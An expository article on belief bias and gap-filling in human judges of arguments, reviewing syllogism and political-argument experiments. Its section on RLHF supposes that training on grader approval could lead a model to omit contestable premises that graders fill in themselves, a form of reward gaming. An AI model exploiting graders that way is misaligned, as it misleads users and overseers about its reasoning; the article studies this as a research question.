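# Belief bias and charitable gap-filling by human judges of arguments

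## Arguments, missing premises and human grades

Belief bias is the tendency to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises by whether one believes the conclusion. A short moral argument shows where it could enter. A government has to choose between two policies, and someone writes:

> Policy A would prevent more deaths than policy B, so the government ought to adopt A.

The conclusion does not follow, though a reader who already favours A may see nothing wrong with the argument. Suppose that A saves more people by confining the whole population to its homes for two years, while B saves slightly fewer and confines nobody. Someone could then accept the death count and still deny, without contradiction, that the government ought to adopt A. The text has no premise connecting what would happen under each policy to what the government ought to do.

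Philosophers often trace this point to David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century about writers who move from "is" to "ought" without explanation. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, reads the complaint as a remark about logic that Hume's contemporaries would have found obvious: the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain anything its premises lack, so premises without an "ought" cannot yield one. Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, discuss an odd exception from the logician Arthur Prior: if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot. The inference would stay valid if any other clause replaced the one about New Zealanders. The policy argument is not an exception of this kind, because its "ought" is the claim it is meant to support.

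One more sentence would repair it:

> When a government must choose between two policies, it ought to adopt the one that would prevent more deaths.

Nobody can accept both premises and consistently reject the conclusion. The added sentence is a bridging premise, an unstated premise that would connect the stated reasons to the conclusion. Other sentences could also make that connection.

### Validity, soundness and strength

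An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines both terms this way and adds that a further premise can never make a valid argument invalid. The original policy argument fails this test. Once a reader learns about the two years of confinement, the death count seems to support the recommendation much less. With the bridging premise in place, learning about the confinement doesn't weaken the inference, so a reader troubled by it has to reject the bridging premise itself.

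So the longer version is valid, but whether it is sound depends on a forecast about deaths and on a moral rule that many people would dispute. A logic tutorial from Lander University gives a simpler example. "You'll do fine, just follow your heart" becomes valid once someone adds the premise that all people who follow their hearts do fine, but the argument is then unsound because some of them don't.

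An argument's strength is the degree to which its stated reasons support its conclusion. The short policy argument has some strength, since most people would count preventing deaths as a reason in a policy's favour, even if other reasons could outweigh it. A judge can therefore correctly call the argument both fairly strong and invalid. Magnus and Mandle imagine someone who proposes a picnic because the weather is gorgeous. They hold that one may treat the remark either as a deduction with a suppressed premise or as a looser inference that needs no extra premise, and that practical reasons settle which treatment to use. A judge asked only whether an argument is "good" could be assessing either its validity or its strength.

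### Arguments with something left out

An enthymeme is an argument with a premise or the conclusion left unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* takes an example from a New Hampshire newspaper. A Humane Society co-ordinator argued that a man who had organised dog fights should go to prison because the usual minor penalties would not deter enough. Her argument depends on two unstated premises, that penalties ought to deter and that prison would deter better. A reader who thinks punishment should aim at restitution will reject the first premise, so the argument gives that reader no good reason to favour prison.

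People often leave premises out of their arguments. In *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, Hitchcock reports on samples of real arguments from scholarly books and from calls to radio talk shows. The conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the spoken ones. Aristotle's explanation for such omissions was that speakers leave out what the audience knows, and the hearer adds it. To show that Doreius has won a contest with a crown for its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympics, because everybody knows about the crown.

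Aristotle's hearer adds a fact that nobody disputes, but a hearer of the policy argument has to add a moral rule, and people disagree about moral rules. Both are examples of gap-filling, which here means supplying a bridging premise that the text does not state. Under the principle of charity, readers should interpret an argument by reconstructing it in a reasonable form, and in many cases that includes filling gaps.

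Hitchcock himself doubts that a premise is usually missing. He points out that people who reason this way are not aware of leaving anything out, even when they reason alone and have no audience to shorten the argument for. He prefers to ask whether an acceptable general rule licenses the step from reasons to conclusion. On his account, the sentence about governments is such a rule, not a premise that someone left out. This objection matters for any claim about what a writer or reader is thinking. It matters less to someone assessing the policy argument, who must still decide whether to accept the sentence, either as a premise or as a rule.

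Only some of an argument's assumptions are bridging premises. Hitchcock credits the philosopher Robert Ennis with distinguishing three kinds of assumption. Some back up a stated premise, as the assumption that the epidemiological forecast is reliable would back up the claim about deaths. Others are presuppositions without which a premise would make no sense, for instance that policies A and B exist. Only the third kind, gap-fillers, makes the conclusion follow. Govier insists on the same distinction in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, because a critic who counts every background assumption as a missing premise will find that all arguments are enthymemes and that none can be complete. So if an experimenter asks what the policy argument assumes and a reader mentions "trust in the forecast", the reader has not filled the gap between the deaths and the "ought".

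### Three questions that a judge may confuse

Someone assessing the policy argument can ask whether the conclusion is true, whether the premises are true, and whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The answer to one question often does not settle the others. If A would prevent more deaths, and the government ought to adopt it because A is also cheaper and fairer, then the premise and conclusion are both true, but the conclusion still does not follow from the premise. In the longer version with the bridging premise, the conclusion does follow, but if the death forecast is wrong, a premise is false and the conclusion may be false too.

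A judge with belief bias accepts the argument for policy A because they already believe A is the right policy. Gap-filling produces a different mistake. The judge may reason flawlessly about whether the conclusion follows, but they add a premise of their own to the ones the argument states.

Govier's discussion of a textbook by Stephen Thomas helps show why the second mistake is hard to notice. Thomas tells students to add premises until an argument is valid, which turns all doubt about the inference into doubt about the premises. This is reasonable on paper, where anyone can attack the added premise. But a reader who silently adds a premise he or she already believes ends up with no doubt at all. The premise makes the inference look fine, and it escapes attention because it is not on the page. Govier remarks that unstated questionable assumptions can lull an unwary audience into accepting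 what it would not have granted on scrutiny. She cites no experiment for this observation.

### How grades train a model

These mistakes matter for artificial intelligence because developers train language models partly on people's judgments of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A grader is a person whose ratings or choices between answers are used to train or evaluate a model.

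It begins with a language model that can already answer questions. For a given prompt, say a question about which policy the government should adopt, the developers sample two answers from the model, and a grader picks the better one. (Some schemes ask for a score instead.) The developers then use a large stock of such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability that a grader prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$:

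$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the graders' choices as closely as possible.

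Next the developers adjust the language model. It produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the kind of answer that graders prefer more probable, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Developers usually add a penalty to discourage the model from moving too far from where it started, as in the method described in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the reward model is used largely to save money, since it can score far more answers than people could read, and developers can refine it in later rounds with new answers and grades. Some newer methods, explained in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), omit the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs,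 so the graders' choices still steer the training.

A basic comparison of this kind records the prompt, the two answers and the grader's choice, but not the reason for the choice. Suppose one answer contains the short policy argument, the other spells out the moral rule, and the grader picks the short one. The grader may like brevity, favour policy A, or have read the rule into the text without noticing. All three reasons produce the same data and so have the same effect on the reward model.

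### Grading a whole answer and grading its steps

A judge who chooses between two whole answers gives a single verdict on everything in them. Outcome supervision, in its simplest form, checks only the final answer, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats preferences between whole answers as an extension of it. Process supervision, or step grading, instead marks each step of the reasoning separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the total reward for process supervision as a sum over the steps, so a bad intermediate step lowers the total even when the final answer is right.

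The best-known comparison comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three kinds of feedback: marks for individual steps, marks for whole solutions, and a check of the final answer alone. A large reward model supplied the first two kinds. Each newly trained model then picked the best of 500 candidate solutions to a problem. Models trained on step marks did best at every amount of training data. Models trained on the final-answer check did worst, and Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning, which the check marks as correct. They also warn that their set of problems probably exaggerates this weakness.

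In mathematics, a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, much as a moral argument can have a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises. Grading each step might therefore help with moral arguments too, but whether it would is uncertain. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) notes that mathematical reasoning normally runs in clear steps with fairly unambiguous errors, and leaves open whether the benefit extends to fields such as law and medicine. In the policy argument, the word "so" marks the step to grade. Step grading makes the grader look at that step, but a grader who supplies the moral rule while reading will still pass it, and the model will get a good mark for the step where the premise is missing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions more generally that step grades are harder to collect and that a model can exploit them more easily if developers specify them badly.

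### Two claims about readers and a conjecture about models

The belief-bias hypothesis is that people's belief in a conclusion sways their judgment of whether it follows from the premises. To test this, researchers need to give people arguments that have the same logical form but differ in how believable their conclusions are, and tell them to judge whether each conclusion follows, not whether it is true.

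High ratings for the policy argument from supporters of A could not show that agreement makes readers fill gaps. A supporter might have silently added the moral rule, or she might have liked the conclusion and never checked the step, which would be belief bias without gap-filling. Telling these apart requires evidence of the added premise, such as readers writing it down when asked what the argument relies on, or later mistakenly remembering reading it. It also requires a comparison with readers who oppose A, since perhaps everyone fills the gap and only the supporters are satisfied with the result.

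The conjecture is that training on human approval rewards omitting contestable premises that graders will supply themselves. An answer that omits such a premise may score higher than one that states it and so invites an objection. If that happens often enough, training will make the omission more common, even if the model has no intention to mislead.

Firm evidence for both claims about readers would not settle the conjecture. Graders could routinely fill gaps and still prefer answers that state their premises. Training could also increase omissions merely because graders like short answers, even if they don't fill the gaps. Direct evidence would have to show that models omit more premises after training than before, and that they omit more where their graders would have filled the gap than where the graders would not.

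## Experiments with syllogisms

Psychologists have tested the belief-bias hypothesis mostly with syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories, such as cigarettes, addictive things and inexpensive things. Its validity depends only on its form, so an experimenter can change the categories to make the conclusion more or less believable without affecting the syllogism's validity. Researchers have run such experiments since the 1920s, but some early ones used badly worded problems or reported weak effects without statistical tests. Most modern studies use a design that Evans, Barston and Pollard made popular with *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983).

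### The 1983 experiments

Two premises from the study are:

> No addictive things are inexpensive.
>
> Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

The premises "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive" imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes does not follow, although nearly everyone believes it. Both premises could be true in a world where cigarettes are the only addictive things, as long as the addictive ones are expensive and some of the others are inexpensive. If "cigarettes" and "addictive things" trade places in the premises, the believable conclusion follows and the unbelievable one does not. This gives four kinds of problem, with valid and invalid arguments for both believable and unbelievable conclusions.

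Evans and colleagues checked how believable the conclusions were by having 32 other people rate them from 1 to 7. "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" averaged 6.25, and "Some cigarettes are not addictive things" averaged 2.81.

In Experiment 1, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic each judged one problem of each kind. The premises appeared inside passages of about 80 words, written like articles on current affairs. In a passage about the public's response to the behaviour of police dogs, for example, students read that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. They then judged whether it follows that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs (it doesn't). The instructions were to assume that everything in the passage was true, and to answer "yes" if the conclusion necessarily followed and "no" otherwise.

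Participants in the three experiments accepted these percentages of the conclusions:

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In Experiment 1, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. When logic and belief supported different answers, the students were right only 27% of the time.

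The two later experiments tested less interesting explanations for belief bias. Experiment 2 checked whether the long passages had distracted people from the premises, and whether having to explain their answers had changed what they answered. One group saw only the premises and another gave no explanations, but the groups' answers did not differ significantly. Experiment 3 gave stricter instructions to use "this information only" and to say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. Participants still accepted two-thirds of the invalid believable conclusions, so it is unlikely that they had simply misunderstood the question.

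Belief affected acceptance more when the argument was invalid. In Experiment 1, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 46 percentage points for valid arguments and by 84 points for invalid ones. The increases were 24 and 53 points in Experiment 2, and 38 and 61 points in Experiment 3. This interaction between logic and belief was statistically significant in the first two experiments and fell just short in the third. Equivalently, validity made less difference to people's answers when they believed the conclusion. In Experiment 2, people accepted valid conclusions more often than invalid ones by 20 points when the conclusions were believable and by 49 points when they were not.

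To someone who favours policy A, the short policy argument belongs with the invalid, believable syllogisms, where people made the most mistakes.

### What people said as they reasoned

Evans and colleagues recorded how participants explained their answers, noting whether each explanation mentioned both premises and whether it brought in irrelevant information from elsewhere in the passage or from outside it. When a conclusion was valid but unbelievable, people who mentioned both premises accepted it 79% of the time, compared with 31% for everyone else. This could mean that attending to the premises reduces belief bias, but some participants may have decided first and looked for reasons afterwards.

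The order in which people mentioned the premises and conclusion is a better clue to how they reasoned. When participants thought aloud while solving the problems, only about a quarter of their explanations began with a premise and moved on to the conclusion. Most of the others began with the conclusion, and many of those never mentioned a premise. Belief bias was weakest when people started from the premises, but they still accepted 54% of the invalid believable conclusions, compared with 73% when they mentioned only the conclusion.

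Some of these mistakes might have been gap-filling. Someone who remembers that coffee is addictive, and silently adds this as a premise, can validly conclude that some addictive things are not cigarettes. People who accepted invalid believable conclusions brought in irrelevant information more often than people who rejected them (60% against 43%). However, the scoring recorded only whether people mentioned such information, not whether they used it as a premise.

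The experiments rule out one kind of gap-filling. The psychologist Russell Revlin had proposed that people reason logically but read too much into the premises, for instance by taking "All A are B" to mean that all B are also A. Evans and colleagues used only premises that mean the same when reversed. "No addictive things are inexpensive" is equivalent to "No inexpensive things are addictive", so a reader who reverses it adds nothing to the premise.

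### Why belief matters more for invalid arguments

According to the selective scrutiny account, people look at the conclusion first. If they believe it, they accept the argument without checking the logic; otherwise, they examine the premises. Validity should then make no difference to how often people accept believable conclusions, as in Experiment 1. But in Experiments 2 and 3, people accepted valid believable conclusions 20 and 24 points more often than invalid believable ones, so at least some of them must have been checking the logic.

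Later authors usually credit selective scrutiny to the 1983 paper, although Evans and colleagues both proposed it there and found it inadequate. If it were right, people who began with the conclusion should have gone back to the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. They did so in 31% of explanations for unbelievable conclusions and 27% for believable ones, too small a difference to explain the interaction.

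According to the misinterpreted necessity account, people examine the logic before they consider belief. If all roses are flowers and all flowers are plants, the premises guarantee that all roses are plants and rule out the conclusion that no roses are plants. In both cases the answer is clear. But the invalid conclusions in the 1983 experiments were neither guaranteed nor ruled out. People may not understand that a merely possible conclusion does not follow, or they may be unsure how to respond to it, so they go by whether they believe it. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992), in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, tested this in two experiments that left out the merely possible conclusions. The interaction disappeared, as the account predicts.

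The result also fits a third account, based on mental models, which Philip Johnson-Laird and Jane Oakhill had applied to belief bias in the 1980s. A mental model is a representation of one situation in which the premises are true. For the premises about cigarettes, someone might start by picturing some cheap, harmless cigarettes and some expensive, addictive whisky. In this situation, some addictive things are not cigarettes. A reader who believes that conclusion accepts it without looking further. If they doubted it, they would look for another situation that fits the premises, such as one in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes. The conclusion is false in that situation, so it does not follow from the premises. When the premises rule a conclusion out, even the first model contradicts it, so a reader who stops there still correctly rejects it. Newstead and colleagues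 ran three more experiments and concluded that people fail to look for alternative models once they have found one that agrees with a believable conclusion.

Misinterpreted necessity and mental models both explain why people accept invalid conclusions that they believe, but not easily why they reject valid conclusions that they disbelieve. When a conclusion is valid, a search for a counterexample should fail. Yet in the 1983 experiments people rejected between 38% and 54% of the valid unbelievable conclusions. Evans and colleagues thought that people were also judging directly whether the conclusion was true, and that this judgment competed with their reasoning.

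Another possibility is that people were judging soundness. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, and a reader who notices it might reject the argument for that reason, despite the instruction to assume that everything in the passage was true. A reviewer objected that unbelievable conclusions come with questionable premises. Evans and colleagues replied that most people did not reason from premises to conclusion on these problems, and that 70% of those who did accepted the argument. False premises are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though they may have led some of the remaining 30% to reject the argument.

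### Worse reasoning or readier acceptance

All three accounts imply that people are worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when they believe the conclusions. But the interaction might also arise if people reasoned equally well about both kinds of conclusion and were readier to say "yes" to the believable ones. Signal detection theory lets researchers measure this readiness separately from the ability to tell valid from invalid arguments. It assumes that each argument gives the judge an impression of its strength, and that the judge accepts any argument that seems stronger than some threshold. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but some invalid ones seem stronger than some valid ones.

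The hit rate $H$ is the proportion of valid arguments that the judge accepts, and the false alarm rate $F$ is the proportion of invalid ones. The function $Z$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that $Z(0.5) = 0$ and $Z(0.84)$ is about 1. Discrimination and response bias are then:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad\qquad C = -\frac{Z(H) + Z(F)}{2}$$

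A $d'$ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell valid from invalid arguments at all. A negative $C$ means that the judge accepts arguments readily, and a positive $C$ means that the judge is reluctant. For the believable conclusions in Experiment 2, $Z(0.86)$ is 1.08 and $Z(0.66)$ is 0.41, so $d'$ is 0.67 and $C$ is about −0.75. The same calculation for all the 1983 rates gives:

| | $d'$, believable | $d'$, unbelievable | $C$, believable | $C$, unbelievable |
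| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 | 0.00 | 1.30 | −1.41 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.67 | 1.43 | −0.75 | 0.41 |
| Experiment 3 | 0.90 | 1.63 | −0.89 | 0.74 |

In every experiment, people were far more willing to accept believable conclusions than unbelievable ones. They also seem to have been worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusions were believable, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Experiment 1, 22 of the 24 students accepted the valid believable conclusion and 22 accepted the invalid believable one, so $d'$ was 0. If one more student had accepted the valid conclusion and one fewer the invalid one, $d'$ would have been 0.58.

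Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that belief bias affects only how ready people are to accept an argument. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) explain the reasoning in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. Psychologists had measured the interaction by subtracting percentages, which works only if a readier judge accepts valid and invalid arguments more often by the same number of points. In signal detection theory this is generally false. A judge whose $d'$ is always 1 might accept 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments with a strict threshold, a difference of 24 points. With a very lenient threshold, the judge would accept about 99% of valid and 92% of invalid arguments, a difference of 7 points. Anyone who compared the percentages would wrongly conclude that the judge's reasoning had got worse.

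Calculating $d'$ avoids this mistake only if the apparent strength of valid arguments varies as much as that of invalid ones. If valid arguments vary more, the formula overestimates discrimination for strict judges and underestimates it for lenient ones. People are strict about unbelievable conclusions and lenient about believable ones, so this error could produce the differences in $d'$ in the table. The rates from each 1983 experiment are compatible with no change in discrimination if the apparent strength of valid arguments varied about 1.6 to 2 times as much as that of invalid ones. We can't tell from the acceptance rates alone whether it did.

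Dube and his colleagues therefore asked people how confident they were in each answer. Counting only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances gives the hit and false alarm rates of a strict judge, and counting less confident ones as well gives the rates of a more lenient judge. Plotted on a graph, these pairs of rates form a line called a receiver operating characteristic. Dube and his colleagues found that the line was curved, and that the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on the same curve. They inferred that believable conclusions make people more lenient without changing how well they distinguish valid from invalid arguments.

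In 2000, Karl Christoph Klauer and colleagues had also criticised the subtraction of percentages, but their statistical model still indicated that belief affects discrimination. In 2011, Klauer and David Kellen replied to Dube and his colleagues that the line is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they had in most earlier studies. If so, the confidence ratings do not show that the 2000 model was wrong.

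Pooling different people's answers creates a separate problem. Trippas and colleagues imagine two people, each with a $d'$ of 1. The strict one accepts 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments, and the lenient one accepts 84% and 50%. Their average rates are 57% and 28%, which give a $d'$ of only 0.76. Pooling can therefore make discrimination look worse than it is for any individual. If people's thresholds differ more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling can also create a difference in $d'$ that no individual has. The 1983 rates are open to this objection because they are pooled over all participants.

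Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a model that allows for differences between people, syllogisms and studies. They found no systematic sign that valid arguments vary more in apparent strength than invalid ones, so $d'$ can be used in an analysis of this kind. Across all the studies, believing a conclusion did not generally change how well people told valid from invalid arguments. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, also attributed belief bias to response bias, using a different signal detection model.

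Belief also seems to affect accuracy in some cases. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, a 2013 study found this effect among people of higher cognitive ability, with complex syllogisms and with unlimited time. The 1983 participants had no time limit and judged difficult syllogisms, so belief may have affected their reasoning as well as their readiness to accept conclusions. The evidence so far clearly shows that belief changes this readiness, and suggests that its effect on how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones depends on the people and the problems.

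A response bias in these measurements doesn't show that people knowingly lower their standards for conclusions they like. Trippas and colleagues point out that the data would look the same if people kept the same threshold for accepting arguments, but a believable conclusion made both valid and invalid arguments seem stronger. The practical result for someone who relies on the judges' verdicts is the same under either explanation. People in the 1983 experiments accepted between 66% and 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

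### When logic interferes with belief

Many psychologists explain belief bias with a dual-process theory, in which Type 1 processes run automatically and Type 2 processes need working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind while using it. In the default-interventionist version of the theory, Type 1 processes quickly produce an answer based on belief, and slower Type 2 reasoning sometimes corrects it. If this is right, a conclusion's logical validity should not interfere when people judge only whether the conclusion is believable, because the belief-based answer comes first.

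Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, found that an argument's validity interferes with judgments of its believability. In their first experiment, 45 students read simple arguments and were cued to judge either validity or believability. One argument started from the premises that a happy child cries and that a child is happy, and concluded that the child cries, which is valid but hard to believe. When validity and believability agreed, the students judged believability correctly 93% of the time, compared with 63% when the two conflicted. Their accuracy in judging validity fell less, from 97% to 73%.

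In the second experiment, 84 students judged simple and complex syllogisms, and the complex ones included the forms that Evans and colleagues had used in 1983. On the complex syllogisms, conflict between validity and believability lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points when students judged believability and by 21 when they judged validity. They judged the validity of the conflicting problems correctly only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

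Trippas and colleagues explain both results with a parallel-processing model. In this model, people start working on logic and belief at the same time, and whichever is easier finishes first and interferes with the other. Belief therefore interferes with logic when a syllogism is difficult, and the direction reverses when an argument is very simple. The evidence for this reversal is not clear-cut, because the simple and complex syllogisms in the second experiment did not differ reliably in how conflict between logic and belief affected the two judgments. The support comes from analysing the complex syllogisms separately and from comparing the two experiments, which used different kinds of argument.

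It is also unclear whether logic caused the interference, because the conclusions of the valid arguments usually matched the wording of the premises. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, separated validity from matching by including some invalid arguments whose wording matched and others whose wording did not. An example of a matching invalid argument is that if a tumour disappears then the cancer is cured, and the cancer is cured, so the tumour must have disappeared. The conclusion repeats the "if" part of the first premise but does not follow, since a cancer might be cured in some other way.

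In their first experiment, 202 students judged either the validity or the believability of such arguments before and after a short lesson in logic. Before the lesson, they called the conclusions of valid arguments believable an estimated 48 percentage points more often than those of ordinary invalid ones. But among invalid arguments alone, matching made a difference of 46 points, so most of the apparent influence of logic could have come from matching.

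The lesson also provided a test of whether people use logic when they judge believability. If they do, learning that the matching arguments are invalid should make those arguments less persuasive in both kinds of judgment. In a second experiment, 130 students had up to three chances to score 90% on a test on the lesson, and three-quarters did. When they judged validity, the advantage of the matching invalid arguments fell from an estimated 93 points to 21. When they judged believability, it did not reliably fall. However, their believability judgments responded somewhat more to real validity than to matching alone, so Ghasemi and colleagues allow that logic may have a small influence.

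Brisson, Schaeken and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, used response times to test whether people who accept an invalid argument still sense that something is wrong with it. One of their invalid arguments concludes that Labradors are dogs because all dogs have legs and Labradors have legs. People took 5.6 seconds on average to wrongly accept believable arguments of this form, and 7.0 seconds to correctly reject unbelievable ones. With valid arguments, by contrast, people took longer to wrongly reject one with an unbelievable conclusion than to correctly accept one with a believable conclusion. Brisson and colleagues interpret this delay as a sign that people had sensed a conflict, and they found no such sign for the invalid arguments.

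In each of these comparisons, though, the slower answer was a "no" to an unbelievable conclusion. People may take longer to say no than to say yes, whether or not they notice a conflict. The quick answers to the Labrador argument therefore don't prove that people missed its flaw, but they are no evidence that anyone noticed it.

### Beyond syllogisms

Syllogisms suit the study of belief bias because an experimenter can say exactly which answers are mistakes. They are much less suited to the study of gap-filling, because an invalid syllogism is not a shortened version of a longer argument and so has no missing premise for a charitable reader to recover. The policy argument does have a missing premise, as do most of the real arguments Hitchcock sampled.

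Everybody also shares most of the beliefs used in these experiments. Hardly anyone denies that some addictive things are not cigarettes, so an experimenter can't compare supporters and opponents of that conclusion, as one could with policy A. Trippas and colleagues also note that such beliefs are not particularly important to the people who hold them.

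## Experiments with contested political and moral arguments

On a disputed topic, researchers can compare how supporters and opponents judge the same argument. If supporters of a policy rate an argument for it more highly than opponents do, the wording can't explain the difference. Psychologists call the tendency to favour arguments for one's own side myside bias.

### Political arguments with a fixed logical form

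*(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies of how liberals and conservatives judge formal arguments about politics. The researchers use "sound" to mean valid, so an argument with false premises counts as sound if its conclusion follows from them.

The 924 participants in Study 1 were visitors to YourMorals.org, a website where volunteers take psychological surveys. They placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative and judged 16 short arguments, half of them valid. Half the conclusions suited liberals (abortion is not murder) and half suited conservatives (tax increases harm the economy). One of the valid arguments started from the premises that all dangerous drugs should be illegal and that marijuana is a dangerous drug, and concluded that marijuana should be illegal. The researchers told participants to assume the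 premises were true and answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from them.

Participants judged 73% of the arguments correctly. The more conservative they were, the more often they accepted conservative conclusions and the less often they accepted liberal ones. If the slopes Gampa and colleagues report are changes in probability, each step on the seven-point ideology scale changed acceptance by about 4 percentage points, or about 24 points across the whole scale.

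Conservatives tend to accept invalid arguments for conservative conclusions and reject valid arguments for liberal ones, while liberals do the reverse. Gampa and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because each side is better at identifying flawed arguments for the other side's conclusions. But a judge who rejected every opposing argument would also catch all the flawed ones, while wrongly rejecting all the valid ones.

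In Study 1, matching the judge's ideology raised an argument's odds of acceptance by about the same factor whether or not the argument was valid. This would be expected if ideology changed people's response bias but not their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. In the 1983 syllogism experiments, by contrast, belief mattered more for invalid arguments.

Study 2 used more conversational arguments, and its 1,489 participants came from the research website Project Implicit. They first practised on four easy arguments and saw the correct answer after each one. Then they judged four political arguments about abortion, capital punishment, affirmative action and government intervention. In the abortion argument, Judge Wilson believes that one has the right to end the life of a living thing if it is not a person. She also believes a fetus is a person, and she concludes that no one has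 the right to end the life of a fetus.

Her conclusion does not follow. The first premise covers only things that are not persons, so it leaves open whether anyone may end the life of a person. A reader could close the gap by taking "if" to mean "only if". An opponent of abortion may find that addition so natural that they don't notice making it. A wrong answer could therefore come from gap-filling as well as from belief bias, and the ratings do not distinguish the two.

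Ideology again affected the ratings. Overall accuracy was only 53%, barely better than guessing, even though everyone had just had the practice session.

In Study 3, Gampa and colleagues gave the same four arguments to a nationally representative sample of 552 liberals and 557 conservatives. The effect was smaller. The more conservative participants were, the higher they rated arguments with conservative conclusions, but ratings of arguments with liberal conclusions did not reliably vary with ideology. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on arguments without political content.

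This lopsided result doesn't show that conservatives are more biased, because the arguments gave liberals less opportunity to show bias. On average, conservatives agreed with the conservative conclusions 1.48 points more than with the liberal ones, while liberals preferred the liberal conclusions by only 0.39 points. Gampa and colleagues conclude that both sides show the bias, that its effects are modest, and that their data cannot show which side is more biased.

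As Gampa and colleagues recount, Feather had already found in 1964 that people's religious beliefs influenced which pro-religious and anti-religious syllogisms they accepted. In 2023, Aspernäs, Erlandsson and Nilsson studied ideological belief bias in syllogisms on a range of political issues. In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) cite this study as evidence that analytical thinking makes people less receptive to misleading political arguments, but they also cite researchers who believe that analytical thinking makes the bias worse.

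### Spanking and television violence

Few everyday arguments are valid, so a judge usually has to decide how much, if at all, the reason supports the claim. Wolfe and Kurby (2016) studied this decision with one-sentence arguments in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*. They call an argument "sound" when its reason is relevant to its claim, a much weaker requirement than validity.

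One argument they class as sound is that spanking is ineffective because families who spank their children early in childhood have to spank them just as often later. The reason is relevant, but the argument is invalid, since the children might have behaved even worse without spanking. One they class as unsound is that television violence causes real violence because children who watch violent shows often comment on them while watching.

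Students reported their beliefs about spanking and television violence in an online survey early in the semester, so the researchers could choose participants by their views. In Experiment 1, 40 students who held a definite view on both topics judged 20 arguments about each. Half of the arguments on each topic supported the claim that spanking works, or that television violence causes real violence, and half opposed it. Within each half, five reasons were relevant and five were not. Participants were told to call an argument "acceptable" if its reason supported its claim and "flawed" if it did not.

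On both topics, students were more willing to accept arguments for claims they believed, whether or not the reasons were relevant. Wolfe and Kurby measured this willingness with the response-bias statistic $C$, and the ability to tell relevant from irrelevant reasons with $d'$. Belief shifted $C$ but made no reliable difference to $d'$, so students distinguished the reasons about equally well for claims they believed and claims they didn't.

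Experiment 2 tested whether having a strong opinion on a topic makes people reason worse about it. Among the 118 participants, students with neutral views discriminated no better than the others. As in Experiment 1, belief affected response bias. The more strongly students believed that spanking works, the more readily they accepted arguments for it (a correlation of −0.42 between belief and $C$) and the less readily they accepted arguments against it (0.24). The pattern for television violence was similar but weaker, and the correlation was not significant for arguments denying that it causes real violence.

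In Experiment 3, 173 students with definite views also answered 18 questions from the American law school admission test, which measures verbal reasoning. Students who scored higher were better at telling relevant from irrelevant reasons ($d'$), with correlations between 0.21 and 0.29, but belief shifted their willingness to accept arguments about as much as it shifted everyone else's. Students with a higher $d'$ showed less belief-driven response bias in Experiments 2 and 3, but only for one of the four groups of arguments, those in favour of spanking.

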